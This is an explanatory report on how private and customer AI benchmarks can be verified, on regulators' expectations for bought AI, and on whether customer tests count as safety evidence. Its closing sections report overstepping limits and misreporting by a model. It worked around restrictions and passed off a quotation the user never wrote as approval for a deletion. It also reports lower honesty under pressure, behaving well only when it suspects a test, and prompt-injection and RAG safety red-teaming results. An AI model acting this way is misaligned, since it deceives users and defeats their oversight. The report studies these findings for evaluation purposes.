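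When a model runs on its developer's own servers, the developer still receives the tasks, and one more organization could now leak them. The outsider also depends on developers accepting its terms. For example, ARC Prize refused to accept Anthropic's storage rule, so Claude Fable 5 had no verified score at its launch. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed scores for the model's successor, Fable 5.2.

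Even a trustworthy outsider has to choose a harness, which can change the score. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% on the hidden games at maximum effort when it could carry forward only its own notes. It scored 98.6% on the same games when the harness used OpenAI's features for managing long conversations. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result. Its runs of Astra cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each, although its testing policy limits each run to $10,000. Amp's runs cost a few hundred dollars, so the main expense for an outsider running a similar test would be the staff time to set it up.

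### Publishing a hash before the test

A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. With SHA-256, a common method, the code always has 64 characters. The code for the word "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the code for "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Anyone with the file can repeat the calculation, but nobody knows a practical way to find a different file with the same code.

Suppose Harvey puts its tasks and rubrics into one file, publishes the file's hash on Monday and tests the models on Tuesday. A year later it gives the file to an auditor, who calculates the hash again. If somebody had changed the price of the fictional software company from $458 million to $485 million after Monday, the two hashes would not match.

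The file should also contain the harness, the time limits and the judge's instructions. A hash of the tasks alone would not change if agents were given more time, as they were in version 4.1 of CursorBench. Owners can still correct mistakes, but they have to publish a new hash each time. With hashes, Amp's readers could have checked whether its test had changed between its two scores for Opus 4.7.

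When one hash covers the whole file, an auditor needs the whole file to check any of it. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, instead hash every task separately, so the owner can reveal one task and keep the rest secret. They first add a secret random string, called a salt, to each task, because otherwise an outsider who guessed the text of a short task could confirm the guess by hashing it. The hashes take up about 67 bytes per task, or 8 kilobytes for 120 tasks, and calculating them takes almost no computation.

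A hash doesn't show that the tasks are good, that they have stayed secret or that the published score came from them. The owner could also prepare several versions of the test, publish a hash of each and later reveal only the most flattering version. Someone outside the company also needs to record when the hash was published, because a company can replace a hash on its own website. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) recommends specifying hashes of test sets in the evaluation protocol, but Amp, Cursor and Harvey don't appear to publish any.

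### Running the test in secure hardware

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so even the company that owns the computer can't read it. The chip also signs a hash of the software it is running. A developer and a test owner can both check this signature before they send in the model and the tasks. The enclave then runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down. Neither side sees the other's secrets, as long as the chip has no security hole and the software doesn't send anything else out.

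*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, supplied private prompts from AILuminate, a safety test that covers subjects such as weapons and self-harm. No model had processed these prompts before. The enclave ran on one NVIDIA H100 chip in Google's cloud. AVERI's staff graded the answers.

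In the trial, two organizations were willing to put real secrets into such a system, but the guarantee was weaker than the design is meant to provide. Keeping the prompts secret from Google still depended partly on trusting Google. Some of the software that ran the model was Google's own, and AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all of it. Google's services also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running.

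Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%, but they take that figure from a 2023 NVIDIA article and don't report a measurement from the trial. They found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) did measure the overhead in *Attestable Audits*, but on a much smaller system. They ran a compressed version of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. Running it inside the enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, 2.2 times the $2.61 it cost outside. The uncompressed model cost only $0.12 on a graphics chip without an enclave. Most of that difference comes from the slow processors, and the researchers expect that an enclave on graphics chips might reduce the total overhead to about five times. That is still far above 5%, so a company should measure the cost on its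 own test before budgeting for it.

Their design also lets users check later whether the model answering them is the one that was tested. That would show whether an early-access score applies to the model on sale.

For a company with 120 coding tasks, secure hardware is probably not worth the legal work yet. To also keep its rubric private, the company would have to put the model judge inside the enclave or run its own judge. Large models would be harder to test this way because they need many connected chips, and the trial used only one chip.

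### Releasing a randomly chosen twin

An owner can write 240 tasks, divide them at random into two sets of 120, use one set for regular testing and keep the other in reserve without sharing it. When the owner or an auditor later runs a model on both, the scores should be about the same. A much higher score on the regular set suggests that its tasks have leaked. The owner can then release the reserve set, which lets outsiders read a fair sample of the tasks and rubrics. After the release, a model may do better on the reserve set because its developer has trained on it.

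The random draw matters because it removes most other explanations for a gap in scores. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) reports that a simple classifier, given only the text of test questions, told two randomly divided sets apart with about 51% accuracy, where chance is 50%. It reached 86% on two sets from different periods. A model could easily score lower on one of those sets without having seen either. Researchers can also commission a twin years later, as they did for GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. They matched its difficulty, the number of steps and the size of the answers, but they may have missed other differences. Braun notes that most benchmarks have no suitable twin.

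Methods for detecting contamination without a matching test for comparison have worked badly. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested several contamination detectors on OLMo 2, an open model whose training data included one part of GSM8K but not another. None could reliably tell the two parts apart.

Rewording the tasks is a cheaper substitute. *CleanScore* (2026) describes an audit that compares each public question with two new versions that keep the same facts, numbers and answer. The auditor does the same with questions that were never public, to measure how much rewording alone changes the score. The auditor also sets the rule for claiming contamination in advance. This method detects whether a model benefits from familiar wording, but it misses a model that has learned the answers, which would do equally well on every version.

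For most customer benchmarks, the main burden of making a twin, a second set of matching tasks, is producing the tasks. At scores near 50%, the difference between two sets of 120 tasks has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so only a leak that raised the score by 13 points or more would stand out. A company that split its existing 120 tasks in half could detect only even larger leaks. Comparing the two scores also can't reveal training on similar tasks, because that would raise both.

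### Checking a random sample

An auditor can check a sample of a test's tasks, but the sample may mislead if the owner chooses it. Karamuk and colleagues prevent this by having the owner first register the hashes of all the tasks with several independent servers. A few seconds later, a public random-number service run by many organizations produces a number that nobody could have predicted, and this number determines which tasks the owner must reveal. If the owner withholds any of them, the audit fails.

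Suppose an auditor draws 12 of 120 tasks, and k of the 120 are faulty. The chance that the sample contains at least one faulty task is

1 − C(120 − k, 12) ÷ C(120, 12),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If Harvey's 17 impossible criteria were in 17 different tasks, the chance would be about 86%. If they were all in one task, it would be only 10%. The auditor would then still have to recognize the fault.

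An owner could cheat by registering the same tasks several times and showing only the best sample. Karamuk and colleagues calculate the effect for 1,000 items of which ten are bad. A single 10% sample misses all ten bad items 35% of the time, but an owner who makes five secret attempts has an 88% chance of getting at least one such sample. The servers therefore accept only one registration under a name agreed beforehand, and the auditor checks directly on the servers what is registered under that name. This works only if the owner can't start again under a new identity.

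The auditor can use the sample to grade the saved answers again or to run the model again. Regrading is more useful for Harvey's tasks because 12 tasks contain about 720 criteria. A judge that got 1% of them wrong would make about seven mistakes, enough for a careful lawyer to notice. Running the model again on 12 tasks gives only a rough estimate of the overall score, with a standard error of about 14 points if the model passes half of them. But it can expose a result that nobody can reproduce, such as a task the model supposedly passed but fails on every new attempt.

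Running the model for such an audit costs about a tenth as much as for the full test, but a lawyer might need days to check 12 memos against their source files. If the auditor publishes the sampled tasks, the owner also has to replace them. Karamuk and colleagues' software is not yet in regular use. They plan to use it first for a video benchmark that several institutions will share.

### Registering tests in advance

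A company can publish a dated plan before it receives a new model, naming the test, the models, the settings and the number of runs. It can then report every result. If all 50 customers in the earlier example had done this, readers would have seen that the average gain was near zero.

The plan should also fix how the company will combine the results. Raza and colleagues would require evaluators to declare and justify the weights in any overall score before they see the scores. Otherwise, in the earlier example of two coding models, the company could make either model win by choosing the share of planning tasks after seeing the results.

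A company that gets early access to a model can keep its test plan confidential by publishing only a hash of the plan, then revealing the plan after the launch. But the company could run the test secretly first and register the plan only if it liked the result. It therefore has to register the plan before it gets access to the model, and the developer would have to confirm when that access began.

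Registration costs little money, but it commits the company to publishing bad results about a supplier it may depend on. Customers don't seem to register their tests. ARC Prize comes closer, though it still chooses which models to test. According to its testing policy, when it tests an unreleased model, it publishes the results within 30 days of the model's public release, and its sponsors can't delay them. It also promises to explain why if it leaves out one of a model's effort settings.

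### ARC Prize's public and hidden sets

ARC Prize combines several of these remedies. ARC-AGI-2, its second set of puzzles, has public tasks that anyone can practice on. During testing, ARC Prize sends 120 semi-private tasks to developers' services but withholds 120 fully private tasks from them. It used tests with more than 400 people to match the difficulty of the sets. It therefore expects a system's scores on them to differ by less than one point unless the system has been fitted too closely to one set.

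ARC Prize accepts a new score for a system submitted by outside researchers only if the public and semi-private results agree, which on ARC-AGI-2 means they differ by no more than three points. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reported 76.1% on the public tasks and 72.9% on the semi-private ones, a gap just over that limit. Land offers innocent explanations, including an unstable connection to OpenAI's service during the semi-private run. OpenAI's zero-retention mode, which protected the hidden tasks, also switched off the model's tools.

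Chance is another explanation. At scores like these, two sets of 120 unrelated tasks would differ by more than three points over half the time, even without a leak. Matching the sets' difficulty reduces such differences, but ARC Prize matched them mainly on how hard people find the tasks, and models may struggle with different ones.

Reading a model's reasoning can reveal a problem with a test. ARC Prize's software gave Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or its colors, but the model wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which is ARC's color code. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues concluded in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that the model knew ARC data well, and that such knowledge helps on hidden tasks when they closely resemble public ones. They couldn't tell whether this was deliberate or how many points it added. Comparing the public and hidden scores would not have revealed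 the problem, because the knowledge would have raised both.

ARC-AGI-3's designers deliberately made the 25 public games different from the 110 hidden ones. This makes practice on the public games less useful, but it also makes a gap between public and hidden scores harder to interpret. The *ARC-AGI-3* design paper describes the public games as easier than the hidden ones, while ARC Prize's current policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. The policy allows a difference of up to 15 points, so a leak that raised a score by ten points could go unnoticed.

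A company choosing a model for its own work has less reason to guard against models trained on similar tasks. Splitting its test tasks randomly into two sets would suit it better, because leaked answers would be easier to detect.

### Which faults each remedy covers

None of these remedies alone shows that the tasks matter. A company could hash 120 trivial formatting tasks, run them in secure hardware, pass every audit and publish every result, and the score would still be a poor guide to a model's usefulness. To check whether a test is representative, an auditor would have to compare its tasks with records of the company's actual work, or its scores with what happens when people use the models. In the last column of the table, "partly" means an outsider can read at least some of the tasks and form an opinion.

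| Remedy | Altered tasks | Leaked tasks | Bad grading | Selective publication | Unrepresentative test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third party holds and runs the test | Yes | No | Partly | If it controls publication | Partly |
| Hash published before the test | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Secure hardware | With a published hash | Prevents leaks during the test | No | No | No |
| Randomly chosen twin | No | Detects large leaks | Partly, once released | No | Partly, once released |
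| Random sample checked by an auditor | With a published hash | No | Yes, if common | No | Partly |
| Advance registration of all tests | With a published hash | No | No | Yes | No |

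## What regulators ask of companies that test the AI they buy

Cursor and Amp decide how to test a model and whether to show anyone the details. A US bank has less freedom, because government examiners can ask how it checked its models, including those it bought. Hospitals, employers and government agencies also test AI that other people built, and official supervision of that testing varies widely.

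### How a hospital's test contradicted the vendor

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and patients do better when doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of developing sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model, although Epic kept its workings private.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 of the University of Michigan's own patients. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. Epic's model had an AUROC of 0.63. Epic had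 reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

With the alert set at a score of 6 out of 100, the model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 cases of sepsis, 67% of the total. Only about one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis, and in most of those doctors had given antibiotics promptly anyway. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, one for every 38 stays it flagged.

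Epic had not miscalculated its model's accuracy, but one of the researchers explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. The model also treated antibiotic orders as a warning sign, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor already suspected an infection. That improves the model's measured accuracy but gives the doctor no new information.

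The meta-analysis supports Michigan's result. It combined three studies covering more than 900,000 patients or stays and found an average AUROC of 0.65, though results varied widely between hospitals.

These figures don't apply to Epic's current model. In 2022 the company released a second version, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients' records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had tuned it first. The new version beat the old one on every measure, and this time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were about right or even too low.

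| Health system | AUROC | Score at which alerts catch 60% of cases | Flagged visits that involved sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

A hospital can't rely on another hospital's alert threshold. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch far fewer cases than it does at 14. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee useful alerts either. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a smaller share of its flagged visits involved sepsis than at Oregon or Emory, because sepsis is rarer among its patients.

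The last column is relevant to how many patients the model can help. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on the model during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis during that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, an alert that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches about 42% of all cases.

Wong and colleagues advise every hospital that adopts the model to validate it locally and plan for false alarms. At the thresholds in the table, staff would handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. As of August 2025, more than 100 organizations still used the first version, and 95 used the second. Wong and colleagues' advice is sensible, but as researchers they can't penalize a hospital that ignores it.

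### Banks that buy models

Banks use models to set prices, detect fraud and predict which borrowers will default, and they buy many of these models from vendors. From 2011 to April 2026, US examiners used guidance best known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. It called on banks to validate their own use of a bought model, even when the vendor kept the code secret, and to compare the model's predictions with what happened to their own customers.

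On 17 April 2026 three federal agencies replaced it with the guidance in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). The main ideas remain. The text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, says a bank should normally validate a model before using it, keep checking it afterwards, and document the work. If the bank urgently needs to use a model before validating it, it should limit that use or monitor the model more closely.

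Suppose a bank buys a model that predicts 2% of a group of borrowers will default. The bank looks up 5,000 earlier borrowers with the same scores and finds that 150 of them, or 3%, defaulted. If the defaults were independent, the standard error would be 0.2 percentage points, so chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference. The bank might adjust the model's estimates for its own customers or raise the discrepancy with the vendor, and neither requires seeing the code.

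The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough influence to get the model changed. An analyst who finds the 3% default rate but can't stop the loans wouldn't meet the last condition. Reviewers can be bank staff or outsiders. The agencies now care more about how rigorous the review is than about which department does it. That makes sense, because a separate department can also approve a model without looking closely.

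Examiners can't criticize a bank simply for departing from the guidance, which contains no enforceable standards. They can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

A footnote in the April guidance excludes generative AI and agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies would soon ask for comments on how banks use these tools. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that the general expectations for risk management at banks still apply to them. A bank that uses a language model to answer customers therefore still has to control the risks, but the guidance doesn't cover how to validate the model.

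Examiners have since gained more specific material. A separate OCC (2026) framework covers banks' use of what the OCC calls "Super Intelligence", including agents, in lending, payments, customer service and other business. It has components such as a defined purpose, testing, vendor risk, records that examiners can audit, and independent challenge. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the states' banking agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, also have new questions, document requests and risk tiers for AI. A bank that uses a private benchmark to choose a language model should therefore expect an examiner to ask about the benchmark.

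### What the EU will ask of deployers

The EU's AI Act assigns most of the testing to the provider, the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name. A company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's language model can therefore be a provider, while the employer that buys the tool is a deployer.

Under Article 26, deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. They must keep any automatic system logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using it. They must also report serious incidents. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

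None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July according to the law firm Cooley, delayed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring. The duties will apply to other high-risk systems in 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the chapter's first three sections, the third of which contains deployers' duties.

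Suppose an employer buys a system that ranks job applicants, and in 2028 its recruiters notice that people who took time off to raise children nearly always end up at the bottom. The employer would have to consider whether the system is discriminating and, if so, report the problem and stop using the system. But Article 26 doesn't require the employer to run a benchmark beforehand. Testing the system on a hundred pairs of invented CVs, with each pair identical except for the career break, might have revealed the problem before any real applicant missed out on a job.

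A private test could therefore help a deployer meet its duty to monitor, but it doesn't replace the provider's own testing. It could also create an obligation, because an employer whose test shows serious discrimination can't easily claim it had no reason to suspect a risk.

### Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot

Singapore tried a more cooperative approach. In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit owned by the country's digital regulator, began a pilot that paired companies using generative AI with specialist testers. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that 17 deployers and 16 testing firms took part, from Singapore and eight other places. The applications came from ten industries, including banking and healthcare. Twelve were for companies' own staff and five were for outside users. In 12 of the 17, a person stayed involved in the work.

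The rules required an application to be in use or intended for use, and excluded prototypes. The tester had to be a different organization from the one that built or deployed the application, and it had to test the whole application because errors can occur even when the language model works well. For example, a hospital assistant might retrieve the wrong patient's record and summarize it perfectly, and a test of the language model alone would miss the error. Checking only the final output might show that the summary was wrong but not why, so the AI Verify Foundation recommends also testing the steps in between.

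Most deployers cared about accuracy, the rules for their particular use, and harmful content. Public benchmarks helped little except in checking for harmful content in applications for outside users. No participant had the right test data ready, so the testers and deployers usually had to create it, often adding deliberate attacks or simulations of rare cases. Human reviewers and model judges were the most popular graders, and many participants warned that people need to check the model judges.

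These findings match the experience of companies such as Harvey and Cursor. The pilot is weaker evidence on whether outside testing makes AI safer or more accurate. It was meant to find good methods and encourage a market for testing, and 17 chosen applications can't show how ordinary ones would perform.

In the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, participants ask for standards under which two testers would reach the same result on the same system, and for a scheme to accredit testers. Outside evaluators gave models different scores on Harvey's private tasks, which shows why standards and accreditation would both be useful. According to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), the foundation and the regulator have continued pairing deployers with testers since July 2025.

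### The US government as a customer

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates purchases for US federal agencies. In August 2025 it opened USAi, a platform where agencies can try different developers' models. FedScoop's *USAi tool lets agencies test for AI biases, GSA official says* (2025) describes three evaluations done before a model joins the platform. One checks for unsafe output such as hate speech, another measures how well the model answers questions, and a third has testers attack the model to find its weaknesses.

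In FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok*, Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, explains that the agency's staff also vary the conditions, testing a model without standing instructions, then with helpful ones, then with harmful ones. They take the results to a safety board, and a family of models must pass the evaluations to be approved.

Agencies began paying for USAi in September 2026. According to FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026), GSA presents the testing as part of what agencies pay for, since it saves each of them from running its own trials. Central testing should avoid much duplicated work on general faults such as hate speech. It is less useful for a specific job, because a model that answers general questions well might still misread a veteran's disability claim.

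GSA also can't see usage data from other agencies' copies of USAi, because it deliberately keeps the copies separate. This protects the agencies' privacy, but GSA can't compare its test results with what happens in their work unless they share the data. In March 2026 GSA enlisted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which also evaluates leading models for severe risks. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), agencies will get tools to measure a model's performance after they start using it.

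The treatment of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, shows that a bad result can have only a limited effect. In September 2025 GSA agreed that agencies could buy Grok for $0.42 per organization, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025). Early the next year, a GSA team warned that without extra safeguards the model complied too readily with unsafe requests. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Grok had stayed off USAi largely because of such concerns, even though officials had been ordered to put its developer's logo on the site.

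GSA replied that it evaluates models rigorously and had followed its procedures. The Pentagon said it looked forward to adding Grok to its own AI platform very soon. The safety findings kept the model off one government platform, but GSA still offered it for sale and the Pentagon still planned to use it.

GSA's newer contracts give the government stronger rights. Under a clause that became mandatory on 19 October 2026, the government can run automated tests of a language model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, and can suspend the model's use at any time. The contractor must also report within seven days any material change that makes the model significantly more biased, less safe or less accurate (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Customers that build private benchmarks rarely get such a warning,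 and their scores can go out of date if the model changes after the test.

The government may also want to keep its tests secret. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, a June draft of the clause let the government test models unannounced on its own benchmarks, without disclosing them beforehand. Like Harvey's private set, a secret government benchmark could contain criteria that no answer can meet, so a contractor whose model failed would want to see the questions before losing the business.

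The vague standard for ideological content adds to this concern. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, supports testing for bias but warns that people can understand "ideological content" very differently (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). An official could therefore reject a model for its politics and describe the decision as a test result. Publishing a definition with examples would make that harder without revealing the test questions.

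### Which conditions commercial benchmarks meet

Banks, EU deployers and federal buyers work under different rules, but five conditions recur. Commercial customer benchmarks meet some of them.

| Condition | US banks | EU deployers from December 2027 | US federal purchasing | Commercial customer benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined use | The bank states the model's purpose | The provider's instructions set it | Often broad | Usually, but seldom with a pass mark |
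| Tester separate from builder | Reviewers need enough independence | The deployer monitors a provider's system | The government tests a contractor's model | Yes for bought models, no for the company's own |
| Records | The bank documents its validation | At least six months of logs | The contractor supplies documents on request | At the company's discretion |
| Right of inspection | Examiners can review the bank's work | Authorities can demand information | The government can test the model | Only by invitation |
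| Consequence for failure | Changes to the model or limits on its use | Suspension and possible fines | Suspension | The company may choose another model |

Companies that only buy models, such as Amp, are well separated from the developers of the models they test. Cursor and Harvey are too, except when they test in-house models such as Grok and Tenet.

Adding a pass mark would take little effort. A company choosing between two coding agents can pick the better one, but a bank also has to know whether the better one is good enough. The bank can't learn that from Cursor's results page, because an acceptable failure rate depends on the work. A programmer can discard a bad suggestion in seconds, whereas a wrong change to payment software could affect thousands of customers.

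Most commercial benchmarks don't give regulators enough access to inspect them. Harvey invited outside evaluators to run its private tasks, but a regulator couldn't rely on that invitation because Harvey was free to withdraw it. An examiner would also need the rubrics, the graded answers and a record of changes.

Commercial benchmarks can have consequences too, though Amp dropped Gemini 3 Pro because of users' complaints, not a bad score. A bank has to answer for its own lending if it relies on a bad validation, but a company that publishes a wrong score is not accountable to anyone for the harm to other buyers who relied on it, unless it broke some other law.

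Meeting all five conditions would not make one company's test valid for another company. The Michigan hospitals couldn't have used Emory's validation to choose their alert threshold, even though both carefully tested the same model. GSA's chief information officer likewise expects each agency to make its own decision about risk after seeing the central results.

Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to maintain its payment software and cites Claude Fable 5.2's 61.3% on CursorBench as evidence that the agent is suitable. An examiner could ask whether the test contains code like the bank's, who checked the grading, and what score would have been too low. The bank couldn't answer these questions from Cursor's results page. It would do better to have the agent attempt 100 repairs that its own programmers made last year. It would set a limit on serious errors in advance and use graders who had no part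 in choosing the product. CursorBench could still help the bank choose two or three agents to test.

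## Whether customer tests can serve as safety evidence

A bank that has watched an agent make 100 repairs has some evidence about whether to let it work on payment software. It has much less evidence about whether the same model would mislead people in other jobs, and none about whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. People call all three "safety" questions, but each requires different evidence.

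A reliability claim covers one product in one use. Supporting it requires tasks from that use, a limit on serious errors, and records of what happens after launch. Customers are the best source of this evidence because they have the tasks and are affected by the errors. Developers usually focus on the model instead. For example, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, the company's tests for lying, cheating and similar behavior focus on the model rather than the apps people use.

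A behavior claim covers a model in all its uses. It might state that the model reports honestly on its own work and stays within the limits people set. This takes many settings and a great many tasks, because the worst failures are rare. If a model fails a share p of tasks, the chance that n unrelated tasks all go well is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A company that runs n tests and sees no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 3 ÷ n. For 120 tests, that limit is about 2.5%, so the company can't rule out a rate of 1%. When Anthropic monitored internal use of Fable 5.1, it caught the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of responses. Ruling out a rate of 0.01% would take about 30,000 tests without a failure.

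A danger claim states that a model lacks some dangerous capability, or that its developer contains the capability safely. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, so for that danger Anthropic can claim only that it contains the capability safely. To test that claim, specialists have to find out what the model can do without its safeguards, and then someone has to attack the safeguards.

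Some dangers also arise before any customer is involved. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody intended. Anthropic considers such harm more likely to come from use inside the company, where models help with research, than from outside use. Customers see only the outside use, and they can't test a model that Anthropic hasn't released.

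### Safety tests by Bloomberg and Microsoft

Bloomberg, which sells financial data and news, has published one of the clearest safety studies by a company that deploys models. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) examines retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up documents and passes them to a model along with the user's question. Many companies use RAG to keep answers factual, but the paper disputes that it also makes answers safer, even when the documents are harmless.

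The researchers asked 11 models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without documents. The documents were the five best-matching paragraphs from English Wikipedia, and another AI model judged whether each answer was unsafe. Adding documents markedly changed how eight of the models behaved, mostly for the worse. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, gave unsafe answers 0.3% of the time without documents and 9.2% of the time with them.

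Only 5.3% of the sets contained a harmful answer to the question, so few of the documents caused the unsafe answers. The table shows the share of unsafe answers for four of the models.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | At least one unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

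In one case, a model read a document about how police use GPS trackers and turned it into advice on evading pursuit. Models also added harmful details from their own knowledge, even when told to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training teaches models to refuse harmful questions but not harmful summarizing tasks, though they didn't test this directly.

Gemma-7B seems to be an exception, but partly because it refused too often. It refused 22.2% of harmless questions that Wikipedia could answer, and a company that counted only unsafe answers would have treated those refusals as good results.

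The study has weaknesses as evidence about Bloomberg's own products. The questions came from public collections, the documents came from Wikipedia, and the models are now old. A flat refusal may also have been easier for the judge to grade than a long answer full of quoted facts, which could have exaggerated the difference. I still expect most of the rise from 0.3% to 9.2% would survive better grading.

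A customer could easily copy this design by asking the same questions with and without documents from its own archive. With 120 questions, it could detect a change as large as Llama-3-8B's, which would mean about 11 unsafe answers with the documents and none without them. The developer's results couldn't replace this test, because testing a model without documents can understate or overstate the risk. Some attack prompts that worked on models without documents failed once documents were added. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) is a newer benchmark for the same kind of system.

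Microsoft builds OpenAI's models into its own products and tests them on a scale few customers could match. More than 70 of its experts spent several weeks attacking successive versions of GPT-5 before the launch in August 2025, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list of developers' disclosures that miclchen compiled with an AI model and spot-checked. Microsoft was also OpenAI's largest investor, which puts it closer to a first party than a customer in ISO/IEC's terms.

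The Fable 5.1 system card describes a newer case, in which an unnamed external partner noticed an unintended action by the model that Anthropic's own tests had not caught.

### What customers can add

Customers run very long tasks and have several agents work together every day, but Anthropic acknowledges that its main automated test of behavior has limited coverage of both.

Customer tests also test the product as users get it, which can differ a lot from the model. Gray Swan, a security company, tested Fable 5.1 with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. In coding tasks, 9.26% of the attempts succeeded. But when a request looks like hacking, the product passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered 95% of the requests in this test. Every successful attack was on Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself and resisted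 all of them, so its own failure rate on such requests is probably below 1%. The 9.26% figure is the relevant one for a customer deciding what to protect, but it would be badly misleading as evidence of how Fable 5.1 itself behaves.

Customers' largest advantage is the volume of their ordinary work. If a company gives an agent 50,000 tasks a month, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 tasks would happen about five times a month, while a benchmark of 100 tasks would miss it 99% of the time. But the company still has to notice the failure. In one case at Anthropic, Fable 5.1 needed a user's explicit approval to delete something, and presented as approval a quotation the user had never written. Someone who saw only the finished task would have thought everything had gone well.

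A fixed private test can also give early notice when a new model is worse in some respect. For example, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 on its automated test, and was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. A customer whose instructions ask a model to make sales claims might notice the lower honesty before anyone else.

### Whether realistic tasks reduce evaluation awareness

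Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model might follow the rules only when it suspects a test. Customers' tasks come from real work, so it is plausible that they arouse less suspicion than invented scenarios, but the available measurements don't establish this, and some suggest the opposite.

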